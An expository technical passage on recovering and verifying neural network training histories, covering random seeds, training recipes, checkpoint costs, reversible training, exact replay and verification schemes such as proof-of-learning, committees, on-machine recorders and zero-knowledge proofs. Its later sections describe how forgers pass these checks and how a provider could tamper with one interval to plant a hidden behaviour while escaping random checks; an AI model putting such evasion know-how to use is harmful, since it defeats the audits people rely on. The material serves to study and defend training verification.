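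### The exact run

None of these experiments recovered the exact sequence of weights that a network passed through. The blends in *WARP* are only substitutes for real checkpoints. But some traces of an individual run survive. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier can distinguish between text generated by models that differ only in their random seed.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) looked only for traces of the starting weights. An untrained language model given random tokens predicts some next tokens more often than others. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token more than 6 percent of the time, and a different seed changed which token was most common. Training largely hides this bias, but a weak trace remains in the last layer's activations. The researchers trained four small models from different seeds and compared each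 with its own starting weights. For each model, the probability of a match this close between unrelated models was between 4 in 10 billion and 6 in 10,000. Comparisons with the wrong starting weights showed no significant match.

This suggests a way to search for an unknown seed, if the investigator knows the architecture and the code that sets the starting weights. For a network with 100 million weights, testing one seed on 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens would take about 20 seconds on a processor that performs 10^14 operations a second. Testing the first 10,000 seeds would take two or three days, and testing all four billion 32-bit seeds would take nearly 3,000 processor-years. With the weakest of the four traces, about six wrong seeds in the first 10,000 would match as well as the right one. The investigator could rule these out by repeating part of the training, if they also had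 the data.

For a run that repeats exactly, an investigator who has the code and the data is therefore limited mostly by computation. Hardware noise makes recovery harder because the intermediate weights then also depend on unrecorded rounding differences. Olmo's file of weights is only large enough to determine about 6.4 billion of these differences, so some are certainly lost if the run had more. If it had fewer, the final weights might still determine them all, but no experiment has tested this.

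## Which training logs shorten the way back to the history?

A training log can give an investigator information that the final weights no longer contain, and it can save computation. A log can supply all of the missing information and still save no computation.

Let c be the complete state of a run at some intermediate update, w the final weights and ℓ the log. With the log supplied free, the investigator still lacks K(c|w,ℓ) bits, or K^t(c|w,ℓ) bits with a limit of t steps. Someone without the log could write it into a program, so

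K^t(c|w) ≤ K^t(c|w,ℓ) + |ℓ| + a small overhead,

and the same holds without the time limit. A log can therefore never save more bits than it contains. Suppose that c is 96 billion bits long, and that K^t(c|w) is close to this when t allows an hour of computing. Then any log that lets a short program produce c within the hour must also be about 96 billion bits long. A log of a few megabytes may still determine c completely, but it leaves the computation to the investigator.

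### Recipes and loss curves

A *recipe* consists of a run's code, settings, random seed and data order. It doesn't include the data, which are much larger and which we assume the investigator has. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded a recipe while training Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, for 1,266 more updates. The log has a 32-byte record for each small group of examples, containing the seed, learning rate and update number. A separate list identifies the examples. The log and the list together take up 4.1 megabytes. Repeating the updates reproduced every bit of the weights and took 3,192 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

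Given such a recipe, K(c|ℓ) is only slightly more than the number of bits needed to write the update's number. If t is too short to rerun the training, K^t(c|ℓ) may still be close to the full length of c. A recipe can therefore make an intermediate state much deeper than it was without one. The recipe gives an investigator information that no computation could supply, such as the data order, so only the computation remains.

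The recipe has to be complete, and a list of training documents is not enough. In four tests on a smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X removed some examples and packed the rest into new batches. Each test gave different weights from a run that kept the remaining examples in their original places. Recording the order need not take much space. Listing it for the roughly 146 million sequences of text used to train Pythia-1B would take about half a gigabyte, but a program can regenerate a shuffled order from its seed.

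*Zeroth-order* fine-tuning allows an even more useful recipe. Each update picks a random direction in which to change the weights, measures the loss after a small move each way along it, and uses the difference to decide which way to go and how far. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZOCheck* that a seed and one number determine the whole update. Including a few settings, the record of an update takes a few tens of bytes, however large the network is. Anyone with the starting weights can use these records to replay the run without the data and without running the network, which usually accounts for most of the computation. In exact arithmetic, anyone with the final weights could also use them to recover the starting weights, because an equal move in the opposite direction undoes each update.

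A loss curve isn't enough to replay training. At four bytes per update, the curve for a run of 143,000 updates takes about 0.6 megabytes. It shows when learning stalled or became unstable, but it can't lower K(c|w) by more than about 4.6 million bits. A written summary is smaller still, but it can save a lot of computation. One line giving the shares of four topics in the training data would replace the 160 training runs used to make the first estimate in *WARP*.

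The table assumes that the run repeats exactly and that the investigator has the data where a replay needs them.

| Log | Approximate size | What the log leaves undetermined | Work to rebuild an intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Megabytes | Nothing | Repeat the run up to that state |
| Zeroth-order records and starting weights | Tens of bytes per update, plus one copy of the weights | Nothing | Repeat the updates without running the network |
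| Recipe and full checkpoints | About 12 bytes per weight for each checkpoint | Nothing | Repeat the run from the last checkpoint before that state |
| Checkpoints of the weights alone | About 2 bytes per weight for each checkpoint | Everything between checkpoints, and part of each saved state | None for the saved weights; otherwise impossible |
| Loss curve | 4 bytes per update | Nearly everything | Impossible |
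| Written summary | Kilobytes | Nearly everything | Impossible |

### What checkpoints cost

EleutherAI's public archive *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains saved states of a billion-weight language model that trained for 143,000 updates. The states come from the start of training, every thousandth update through the last, and ten of the first 512 updates.

A full state is much larger than the weights. Pythia's training method, Adam, calculates a *gradient* for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. It keeps running averages of the recent gradients and of their squares, together called the *optimizer state*, and uses them to set the size of the next change. Each average takes four bytes, and so does a precise copy of the weight, so a full state takes 12 bytes per weight, or about 12 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. The 16-bit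 weights that people download to run the model take only two gigabytes. Someone who resumed training from them would lack the averages and half the bits of each weight, so the next update would already differ from the original.

Suppose that a run has T updates, that a full state takes S bytes, and that engineers save C states at equal intervals, beginning with the initial one. The storage is C·S bytes. The hardest state to rebuild is the one just before the next checkpoint, which takes

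T/C − 1

updates. For Pythia-1B, each update processed about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly two minutes' work for a processor that performs 10^14 operations a second.

| Saved states (C) | Storage | Updates to repeat, at worst | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 GB | 142,999 | 7 months |
| 13 | 160 GB | 10,999 | 16 days |
| 143 | 1.7 TB | 999 | 35 hours |
| 1,430 | 17 TB | 99 | 3.5 hours |
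| 143,000 | 1.7 PB | 0 | None |

EleutherAI's archive corresponds to the third row, not counting the early checkpoints and the final state. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same proportion in practice. Saving states every 2,000 updates instead of after every one cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

Developers who release checkpoints choose very different spacings. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a suite of language models released with 386 full training states, the data order and the code. Most of the released states are 40 billion tokens apart, about 19 times the spacing of Pythia's, although the developers saved states twice as often during training.

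How much a checkpoint helps also depends on the question. Abdullah X asked what the weights would have been if certain examples had contributed nothing to training. To answer this, the replay has to start before the first of those examples. If m of them are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the first comes, on average, about 1/(m + 1) of the way through. Even with a checkpoint right before it, the expected replay covers about m/(m + 1) of the run, which is half for one example and 95 percent for 20. The test on Pythia 2.8B had 1,013 such examples, and the replay had to start from the beginning.

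### Work-reducing information

Sunehag's *work-reducing information* describes more exactly what a checkpoint contributes. The definition compares two systems that differ only in one stored item and get the same task and the same allowance of extra input. If both can complete the task but the system with the item needs less work, the item is work-reducing information, and the difference is the amount of work it saves. In rebuilding Pythia-1B's state at update 142,999, the checkpoint at update 142,000 saves 142,000 updates.

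Sunehag calls an item's effect an extension of attainability if the system can't complete the task at all without the item. A recipe usually has this effect, because an investigator who lacks the data order and can receive only a few extra bits can't rebuild the state with any amount of work.

If a training run repeats exactly, a developer with room for only one kind of log should keep the recipe. Running it once regenerates all the missing checkpoints, but no computation can recover a data order that nobody recorded and the weights don't determine.

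The more often a saved state is reused, the more work it saves. Sunehag's example is the cache of intermediate results that a language model builds when it reads a prompt. If each of k attempts would otherwise have to rebuild the cache, keeping it saves k times the work of building it. Similarly, an investigator might test 100 guesses about the last thousand updates of Pythia-1B. Starting every test from the beginning of training would take 14.2 million extra updates, and one 12-gigabyte checkpoint from just before the last thousand would avoid them all. But if the investigator could save the same state during the first test, having the checkpoint in advance would save only 142,000 updates.

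### Running a computation backwards

Recovering earlier states from the final one by undoing the updates is difficult on ordinary computers because many of their operations discard information. Overwriting a number with zero, for example, leaves no record of the earlier value.

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to make any computation reversible. The computer records on a separate *history tape* whatever each step would discard. When it has finished, it copies the result and runs backwards, using the tape to undo each step and erasing the tape as it goes. This leaves only the original input and the copied result, and takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation. Bennett wanted to avoid the heat that computers give off when they discard information. Rolf Landauer had argued that this heat must be at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules per bit at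 room temperature.

The drawback is that the tape needs a record for every step. Bennett's remedy was to divide the computation into segments and save a *restart dump*, in effect a checkpoint, after each one, so that the computer can clear the history tape before starting the next. Suppose a computation has a million steps and each dump takes 100 units of storage. With 100 segments of 10,000 steps, the tape needs 10,000 units and the dumps another 10,000, so the total is 20,000 instead of a million. In general, n steps with dumps of size s need about 2√(ns) units. To erase the dumps as well, the computer must perform every step twice forwards and twice backwards.

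In 1989 Bennett extended the method to many levels. Suppose a computer can create each saved state from the one before it, but can erase a saved state only by reversing that operation, which requires the earlier state again. To get from state 0 to state 2, it creates state 1, creates state 2, and then erases state 1, which takes three operations. To reach state 4, it gets from 0 to 2 in three operations and from 2 to 4 in three more, and then erases state 2 by reversing the first three. Each doubling of the distance triples the number of operations and adds one to the number of saved states the computer must hold at once. Reaching state 1,024 takes 3^10 = 59,049 operations, about 58 times as many as going there directly, but the computer never holds more than 11 saved states besides the first.

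Dividing the run into more parts at each level reduces the extra time but requires more saved states. With enough parts, a computation of T steps takes time proportional to T^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, while the storage grows only with the logarithm of T. However, the constant factor in the storage grows exponentially as ε shrinks. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* represents the saved states as pebbles on a line of steps. It proves that Bennett's method simulates the most steps for a given amount of extra storage, among all methods this game can represent.

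### Training in reverse

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, ran neural network training backwards to find out how small changes to a run's settings would have affected its result. The calculation starts from the final weights and visits every earlier state in reverse order, and saving all those states took too much memory.

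Their networks trained with *momentum*. Each weight w has a velocity v. An update first adjusts the velocity and then moves the weight:

v' = γv − (1 − γ)g(w)

w' = w + αv'

Here g(w) is the gradient, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes old velocities fade. Anyone who knows w' and v' can subtract αv' from w' to get w, recalculate g(w) from the same batch of data, and solve the first equation for v. Without momentum, the update is w' = w − αg(w). Undoing it means searching for a w that the update would take to w', and there may be several.

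Even with momentum, the reversal fails on a real computer, because multiplying by γ discards digits. Suppose that γ is 9/10 and the velocity, stored as a whole number, is 47. Dividing by 10 gives 4, with a remainder of 7, and multiplying by 9 gives 36. Every velocity from 40 to 49 leads to 36, so the computer must save the remainder. Maclaurin and colleagues found a compact way to do this. All the numbers from 36 to 44 give 4 when divided by 9 and rounded down, so the computer can take a previously saved number between 0 and 8 and store it in the velocity by adding it to 36. Saving a remainder between 0 and 9 takes 3.32 bits, and moving a number between 0 and 8 into the velocity frees 3.17, so each update adds only 0.15 bits of storage per weight. With γ at 0.98, it adds 0.029 bits, about a thousandth of what saving a 32-bit number would take.

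This loss comes from the aim of training as well as from the limits of computer arithmetic. Maclaurin and colleagues observe that an ideal training method would reach the same optimum from every starting point, so no one could identify the starting point from the final weights.

The number of discarded bits also grows with each update. The method uses 64-bit numbers for weights and velocities, so a full checkpoint takes 128 bits per weight. At γ = 0.9, 840 updates discard about 128 bits per weight. Beyond that, saving one checkpoint and replaying forwards from it takes less storage than saving the discarded bits.

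*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) returned to replaying, introducing an algorithm called REPLAY for the same kind of calculation. REPLAY divides a run into k stretches and saves the state at the start of each. It then goes back to the last stretch, divides that into k parts, and repeats this until all the states of a stretch fit in memory. After using those states, it deletes them and moves to the stretch before. Because it can delete what it no longer needs, it avoids most of the extra work in Bennett's scheme. It needs roughly k·log_k(T) saved states and 1 + log_k(T) runs of the training. For Pythia-1B with k = 10, that is about 52 states, or some 620 gigabytes, and about six runs' worth of computation. Saving every state would take 1.7 petabytes.

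Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to networks with billions of weights and training runs of thousands of updates. They did not use reversible training because even simple methods without momentum are not reversible and because reversal causes numerical problems. Some networks still use reversal internally. *Depth Memory* (2026) mentions designs that recalculate each layer's input from its output, and others that recalculate the earlier states of a network reading a sequence and store the information that its forgetting step discards. These designs reduce memory use during a single update, but they don't recover earlier weights.

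### Records that look like noise

A file of these discarded bits would probably look like noise, and Bennett's history tape can too. His 1973 paper points out that the history tape, unlike a tape of truly random data, can be erased reversibly because of a "subtle mutual redundancy" between the tape and the machine that wrote it.

In the extreme case, each of two records is pure noise without the other. In Bennett's example, a deep string x is disguised by XORing it with coin tosses r, which flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1. If x is the list of 50,000 nonces, no test on r or r XOR x alone can show that the nonces exist. Someone with both strings can recover the list in a million bit operations, instead of the 52 trillion steps of the original search. Conditional on either string, the other is as deep as x.

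An archivist therefore can't judge a log's value from the log alone. Suppose that, to save space, a developer stores only the XOR of each full checkpoint with the next one. Neighbouring checkpoints mostly agree in the leading digits of each weight, so these digits become zeros and compress well, while the last digits still look random. An investigator who has one full checkpoint, such as the final one, can recover all the others in turn. The published 16-bit weights would not be enough, because they lack the last digits and the optimizer state. If no full checkpoint survives, the investigator can't recover any of them exactly from the log, even with unlimited computing power.

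### Repeating a run exactly

Replay is exact only if the computer performs the same arithmetic again, including the same rounding. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. Adding 1 a second time also gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and different processor models split them differently. Su and colleagues also attribute such differences to scheduling, mixed precision and *fused kernels*, which combine several operations into one.

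If nobody controls or records the rounding, a replay will usually produce a network that behaves much like the original but has different weights. The checkpoints, which anyone with the recipe could otherwise have regenerated, may then be the only surviving record of the actual states.

One remedy is to fix the order of the arithmetic. Abdullah X turned off the features that choose between calculation methods by speed or reduce precision automatically, required deterministic algorithms, and reset the random number generators before every small group of examples. The log also records the exact versions of the software, model and data, and the type of processor. PyTorch, the software used, doesn't guarantee identical results across versions or devices. All the exact replays ran on a single processor under these settings, so they don't show that the same approach works on thousands of processors,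 where the order of additions also depends on how the machines combine their results.

Another remedy is to record how sums were rounded. In principle, a log needs an entry only for sums so close to the boundary between two representable numbers that different processors might round them differently. Exactness can still require much more storage and data transfer, however. Su and colleagues' method, which tolerates small differences and saves a state every 2,000 updates, needed about 1,150 times less of both than a deterministic method. Part of that reduction came from the wide spacing of the saved states.

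Replaying a training run exactly can require repeating even moves that should cancel out. In zeroth-order training, the computer moves the weights a small distance one way, twice as far back, and then forward again by the first distance. Each move involves rounding, so the weights don't return to exactly the same values. When Sun and colleagues skipped these moves in a 16-bit replay, the errors were larger at each length they checked, from 200 updates to 800. A replay that repeated every move in order matched the weights from the original run bit for bit.

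Real logs are often incomplete. An appendix to *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) gives the random seeds, learning rate schedule and batch size of its experiments, but the available log doesn't preserve the processor model or exact driver version. If 30 processors and 30 drivers are plausible, there are 900 combinations, so the log lacks about ten bits. To recover them, an investigator might have to replay the training 900 times and check each result against the final weights, which would be prohibitive for a large network, though only a nuisance for a small one.

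Published checkpoints can have similar gaps. *Pythia*, an independent guide to EleutherAI's released files, found that the sampled states include the position in the learning rate schedule and the state of the random number generator, but naming and coverage are inconsistent. It treats exact continuation as unproven until someone resumes from a checkpoint, runs one update with the same software and arrangement of processors, and reproduces the original loss and next state. For Pythia-1B, that next state would be available only for the first two updates. Checking the states saved after updates 4, 8, 16 and so on would require starting from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeating all the updates in between.

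## Can a training log be checked without repeating the training?

A log helps an investigator only if it is genuine. A developer who wants to hide some of the training data, or a thief who wants to claim a stolen network, has a reason to write a false one. Repeating the run would usually expose a false log, but that takes as much computation as the original training.

Logical depth seems to offer a safeguard that takes less computation. If the checkpoints in a genuine log are deep, then by the slow growth law a fast process is very unlikely to produce them from shallow inputs.

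A forger can submit any record that passes the check, not just the genuine checkpoints, and the depth of one acceptable record implies nothing about the depth of the others. The check keeps forgers out only if every record it accepts takes a lot of computation to produce, including records that no honest run would ever generate. The slow growth law doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't rule out a shallow record that passes.

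The forger's inputs may also be deep. A thief already has the finished weights, and a fast process can turn one deep object into another. The difficulty of forging a record then depends on the conditional depth of an acceptable record given those weights, which could be small even if the weights are very deep.

The list of 50,000 nonces is a log without these weaknesses. Checking it takes one hash per nonce, but unless the puzzles have a shortcut, a forger who starts with a fresh first block must do the full search to make any list that passes. Cryptographers call such a list a *proof of work*. Training has no test this exact. Processors round numbers differently, so a checker usually has to accept results that are slightly off, and a checker who tests only part of a run will accept any record that is correct in that part.

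For a given recipe, only one sequence of states would pass an exact check of the whole run. The check would require as much computation as training, but it could take less time because different machines can start from different checkpoints. With a checkpoint every thousand updates, 143 processors could check Pythia-1B's entire run in about 35 hours, while one processor would need seven months.

### Proof-of-learning

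*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) adapts proof of work to training. The trainer saves the weights every k updates and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. The trainer then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have had it first.

The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like a random sample from the distribution the trainer named. Without this test, a thief could present a stolen network as a random starting point and train it for a few more updates. If the run started from an existing network, that network needs its own record.

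Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and recomputes the Q intervals with the largest movement in each pass through the data. Honest updates tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues expected shortcuts to leave large jumps. The verifier accepts an interval if the recomputed weights are within a distance δ of the recorded ones, which allows for hardware noise. If a pass has 1,000 updates, with k = 10 and Q = 5, the verifier repeats 5 percent of the training.

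Jia and colleagues wanted forging a record to take at least as much work as training, whether the record was valid, meaning a verifier could reproduce it in full, or invalid but still able to pass verification. They assumed that the forger had the finished weights, the data and the settings, but not the trainer's random choices, and argued that reconstructing a path backwards from the weights would take at least as much work as training forwards. However, an argument about particular methods of forgery doesn't rule out others. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers constructed records that passed verification with less work than honest training.

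### Checking intervals at random

In newer designs, the intervals are chosen at random after the trainer has fixed the record. To fix it without handing it over, the trainer publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the data. Commonly, the trainer hashes every piece of the record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the fingerprint, is left. For a record of a billion pieces, the trainer can later reveal any one piece along with about 30 hashes, and the verifier can confirm that they produce the published fingerprint.

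Suppose that a fraction f of the intervals is false, and that recomputing a false interval always exposes it. The chance that a record survives m random checks is then at most

(1 − f)^m.

If a tenth of the intervals in a run are false, ten random checks will miss all of them up to 35 percent of the time, and 29 checks will miss them less than 5 percent of the time. But if only one interval in 1,000 is false, 29 checks will miss it 97 percent of the time. Random checks can therefore usually catch a trainer who skipped much of the work, but will probably miss one who tampered with a single interval, for example to plant a hidden behaviour.

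Nguyen and colleagues tested random checks on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In their system, SciCheck, the trainer posts the exact recipe to a public ledger before the run. During the run, the trainer saves a checkpoint every 50 updates, commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, and reports 15 or 16 statistics per update, such as the size of the gradient. The verifier recomputes ten intervals between checkpoints, but also does a complete training run to learn what statistics an honest run produces and how much noise to tolerate.

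When a tenth of the run was fake, 31 to 49 percent of the records passed the recomputation, and none passed when half was fake. Most of the passes were luck, but in one case a check landed on an interval where 35 of the 50 updates were genuine, and the record passed because the tolerance was loose. Three statistical detectors could hardly tell the partly fake runs from honest ones, because the forger had filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of genuine updates.

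Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the network again, mostly because of the verifier's own run. Recomputing the ten intervals took less than 1.5 seconds and was about as accurate alone as the whole system, so the verifier's run added little except a way to set the tolerance.

The system relies on a verifier who follows the rules and on random choices that the trainer can't predict. It also doesn't yet check that each interval starts where the previous one ended, or that the last one ends at the submitted network. A trainer could commit to an honest run of one network and submit another. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing the hashes would fix this.

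### Committees and deposits

Su and colleagues developed OVIG for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a network. The provider saves the trainable weights and any optimizer state at regular intervals, then publishes commitments to them on a blockchain. A random draw selects some of the intervals, and every member of a committee replays the training in them.

The members compare gradients instead of weights. They calculate one gradient at the recorded end of the interval and another at the replayed end, and check the whole distribution of differences against limits measured on honest runs on different processors. A single distance between two sets of weights can hide a change concentrated in a few weights.

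To test this, Su and colleagues simulated a provider who altered updates to change chosen predictions while staying within the check's limits. With intervals of 2,000 updates, every attack on a four-billion-weight language model succeeded under a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, but none succeeded under the gradient limits. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably have missed such changes. In a related experiment without these limits, the attacks changed all ten chosen predictions of an image classifier but lowered its accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

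For a run of a million updates to 24.9 million of the language model's weights, Su and colleagues estimate an overhead of 14.3 percent. The estimate assumes five committee members, intervals of 2,000 updates and a sample of 5 percent of those intervals, and it excludes the work of measuring the limits beforehand. Customers must trust that most of the committee is honest and that whoever set the limits did so honestly. The task's data must also be public.

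A provider who tampers with one interval still has a 95 percent chance of escaping the draw. The deterrent is a deposit, which the provider loses if the committee rejects the run. Suppose that the tampering saves no work but is worth V to the provider. Allowing for a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, honesty pays better only if the deposit and the fee together exceed

0.95·V / (0.05 − 0.005),

or about 21 times V. This may be practical against a provider who wants to save on electricity. Against a saboteur who values a hidden change at $10 million, it would take more than $200 million.

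### A recorder on the trainer's machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the recomputation to the trainer's side. A program running alongside the training takes fingerprints of each batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after every update. It adds them to a chain of signed records, each containing a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. Once an update's fingerprints are in the chain, a number calculated from them determines whether the program replays the update. It replays about 1 percent of updates.

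The fingerprint of the weights must be quick enough to compute at every update. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. Changing only a few weights almost certainly changes this product. A forger would have to alter many weights to keep the product the same, and a replay is more likely to detect that.

Without repeating any training, the verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended, and matches the final weights to the chain. It also confirms that the program replayed the updates it was supposed to. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, recording increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. A single false update has a 99 percent chance of escaping replay, but the chance that 300 all escape is about 5 percent.

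This design requires trust in the recording program, which runs on a computer that the trainer controls. In the formal proof, a cryptographic method guarantees that nobody has altered the program. The fast version instead scrambles the program's code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract, imitate or modify it. Anyone who did any of these could sign a false chain.

The proof also requires a limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the update rule f:

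K(f) ≤ B.

Without this limit, a trainer could hide a dataset, or even the finished weights, in the declared update rule, and every replay would still confirm that the run had followed the rule. Liu and Sharma suggest using the length of the compiled program, which is an upper bound on K(f).

Because the chain covers every batch, it can also be evidence that a document was absent from the training data. The test of training order by Kuditipudi and colleagues can't provide such evidence, since a network that retains traces of the declared documents may also have been trained on others. However, the chain identifies exact sequences of tokens, so it wouldn't reveal a paraphrase of the document.

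Sealed hardware that signs a statement of what it ran could replace the scrambled program, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that users would then have to trust the manufacturer. Alternatively, several providers can do the same run, which works if at least one is honest. When two disagree, a referee can compare their states halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. For 143,000 updates, the referee needs about 18 comparisons and then recomputes a single update. The referee does little computation, but the other providers have still repeated the training, and the arithmetic must be exactly reproducible.

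### Quick to verify, slow to perform

Cryptographic proofs can catch even a single false update without repeating the run. They work because checking an answer can be much faster than finding it. Rūsiņš Freivalds gave a simple example in the 1970s. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product C, we can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 3n² multiplications, or nearly 1,400 times fewer when n = 4,096. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

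*Zero-knowledge proofs* apply the same principle to whole computations and keep the weights and data secret. The trainer commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate values, then proves that they satisfy the equations of the computation.

Many of these equations involve very long sums, which a method called *sumcheck* can verify quickly. Suppose the trainer claims that a polynomial g in 30 variables sums to v over all 2^30 (about a billion) ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1.

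In the first round, the trainer sums g over every variable except the first and sends the result, a short polynomial in the first variable. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to v, then picks a random number for the variable. The trainer must now prove that the remaining sum equals the polynomial's value at that number. After 30 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier only has to check g at one point.

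If v is wrong, the trainer has to send a false polynomial in the first round. A false polynomial of degree d agrees with the true one at no more than d of the p numbers the verifier might pick. At any other number, the trainer must prove another false claim. The chance that the false claim goes undetected through all 30 rounds is therefore at most 30·d/p. With d = 2 and p near 2^61, this is about one in 2^55. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages can replace the verifier's random choices, so the trainer can write out the entire proof as a short certificate.

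The number of rounds is only the logarithm of the number of terms, but the trainer has to process every term. Xia and colleagues report that proving one update takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, even when the update changes only a small add-on to the network. That is about 1,000 times as long as the update takes. Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds. At the same ratio, Abdullah X's 53-minute run would take about 37 days to prove. Proving is slow partly because many proofs use whole numbers of about 256 bits, while the processors are built for 16-bit arithmetic, and partly because the proof must account for every intermediate value. For a model with seven billion weights, proving one such update takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although the computer can handle one layer at a time.

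*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that produces a proof at the end of each update. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the trainer skips or reorders updates, changes the settings or uses data outside an approved set. Xia and colleagues note that such proofs can be combined into one certificate for a whole run. A verifier can then check the run without repeating any of the training, and needs to trust only the cryptography.

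Such a certificate doesn't make the weights shallower, since anyone without them still needs to do the training. It also doesn't prove that the weights are deep, because a faster program of similar length might exist, and it can't show how many other runs the trainer tried and discarded.

Existing systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the processors performed, because they convert the network to whole-number arithmetic. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to prove the actual floating-point operations. The trainer would commit to the data, starting weights and architecture, publish hashes of intermediate values throughout the run, and prove parts of the computation that an auditor picks at random.

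They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mainly because the arithmetic must be made repeatable. The estimate doesn't include the cost of the proofs. The system is only a design so far, and they expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months.

If the trainer produces all the commitments, they might describe a consistent computation that has nothing to do with the real run. The same proposal tries to address this by having the auditor install a device that records the traffic between the trainer's machines.

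### Checking the result instead

Some proofs ignore the history and deal only with the finished network. They work best for simple models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, whose loss L has a single lowest point w*. If L curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, then

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / μ,

where ∇L(w) is the gradient at the weights w. One gradient, calculated over the whole dataset, therefore limits how far w can be from the best possible weights.

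In 2025 Gefei Tan and colleagues based zero-knowledge proofs of training on this kind of closeness, which they call *optimum vicinity*. The work needed to produce such a proof doesn't grow with the number of updates. The proof also prevents a trainer from biasing the model by choosing a favourable random seed, which would still be possible with a perfect proof of the run. But weights near w* could have come from any starting point by any route, so the closer the weights are to w*, the less can be learned from them about their history.

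A deep network's loss generally has no single lowest point, so Liang and colleagues instead prove what the loss is on a set of test texts. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, because a trainer who knew the texts could train on them. For a test of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. Neither time depended on the length of the original training.

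Like Sunehag's acquisition depth, this test accepts any network that performs well enough. Even if every such network takes a long computation to produce, the person submitting it may not have done that computation. Someone who stole the weights could pass as easily as the developer.
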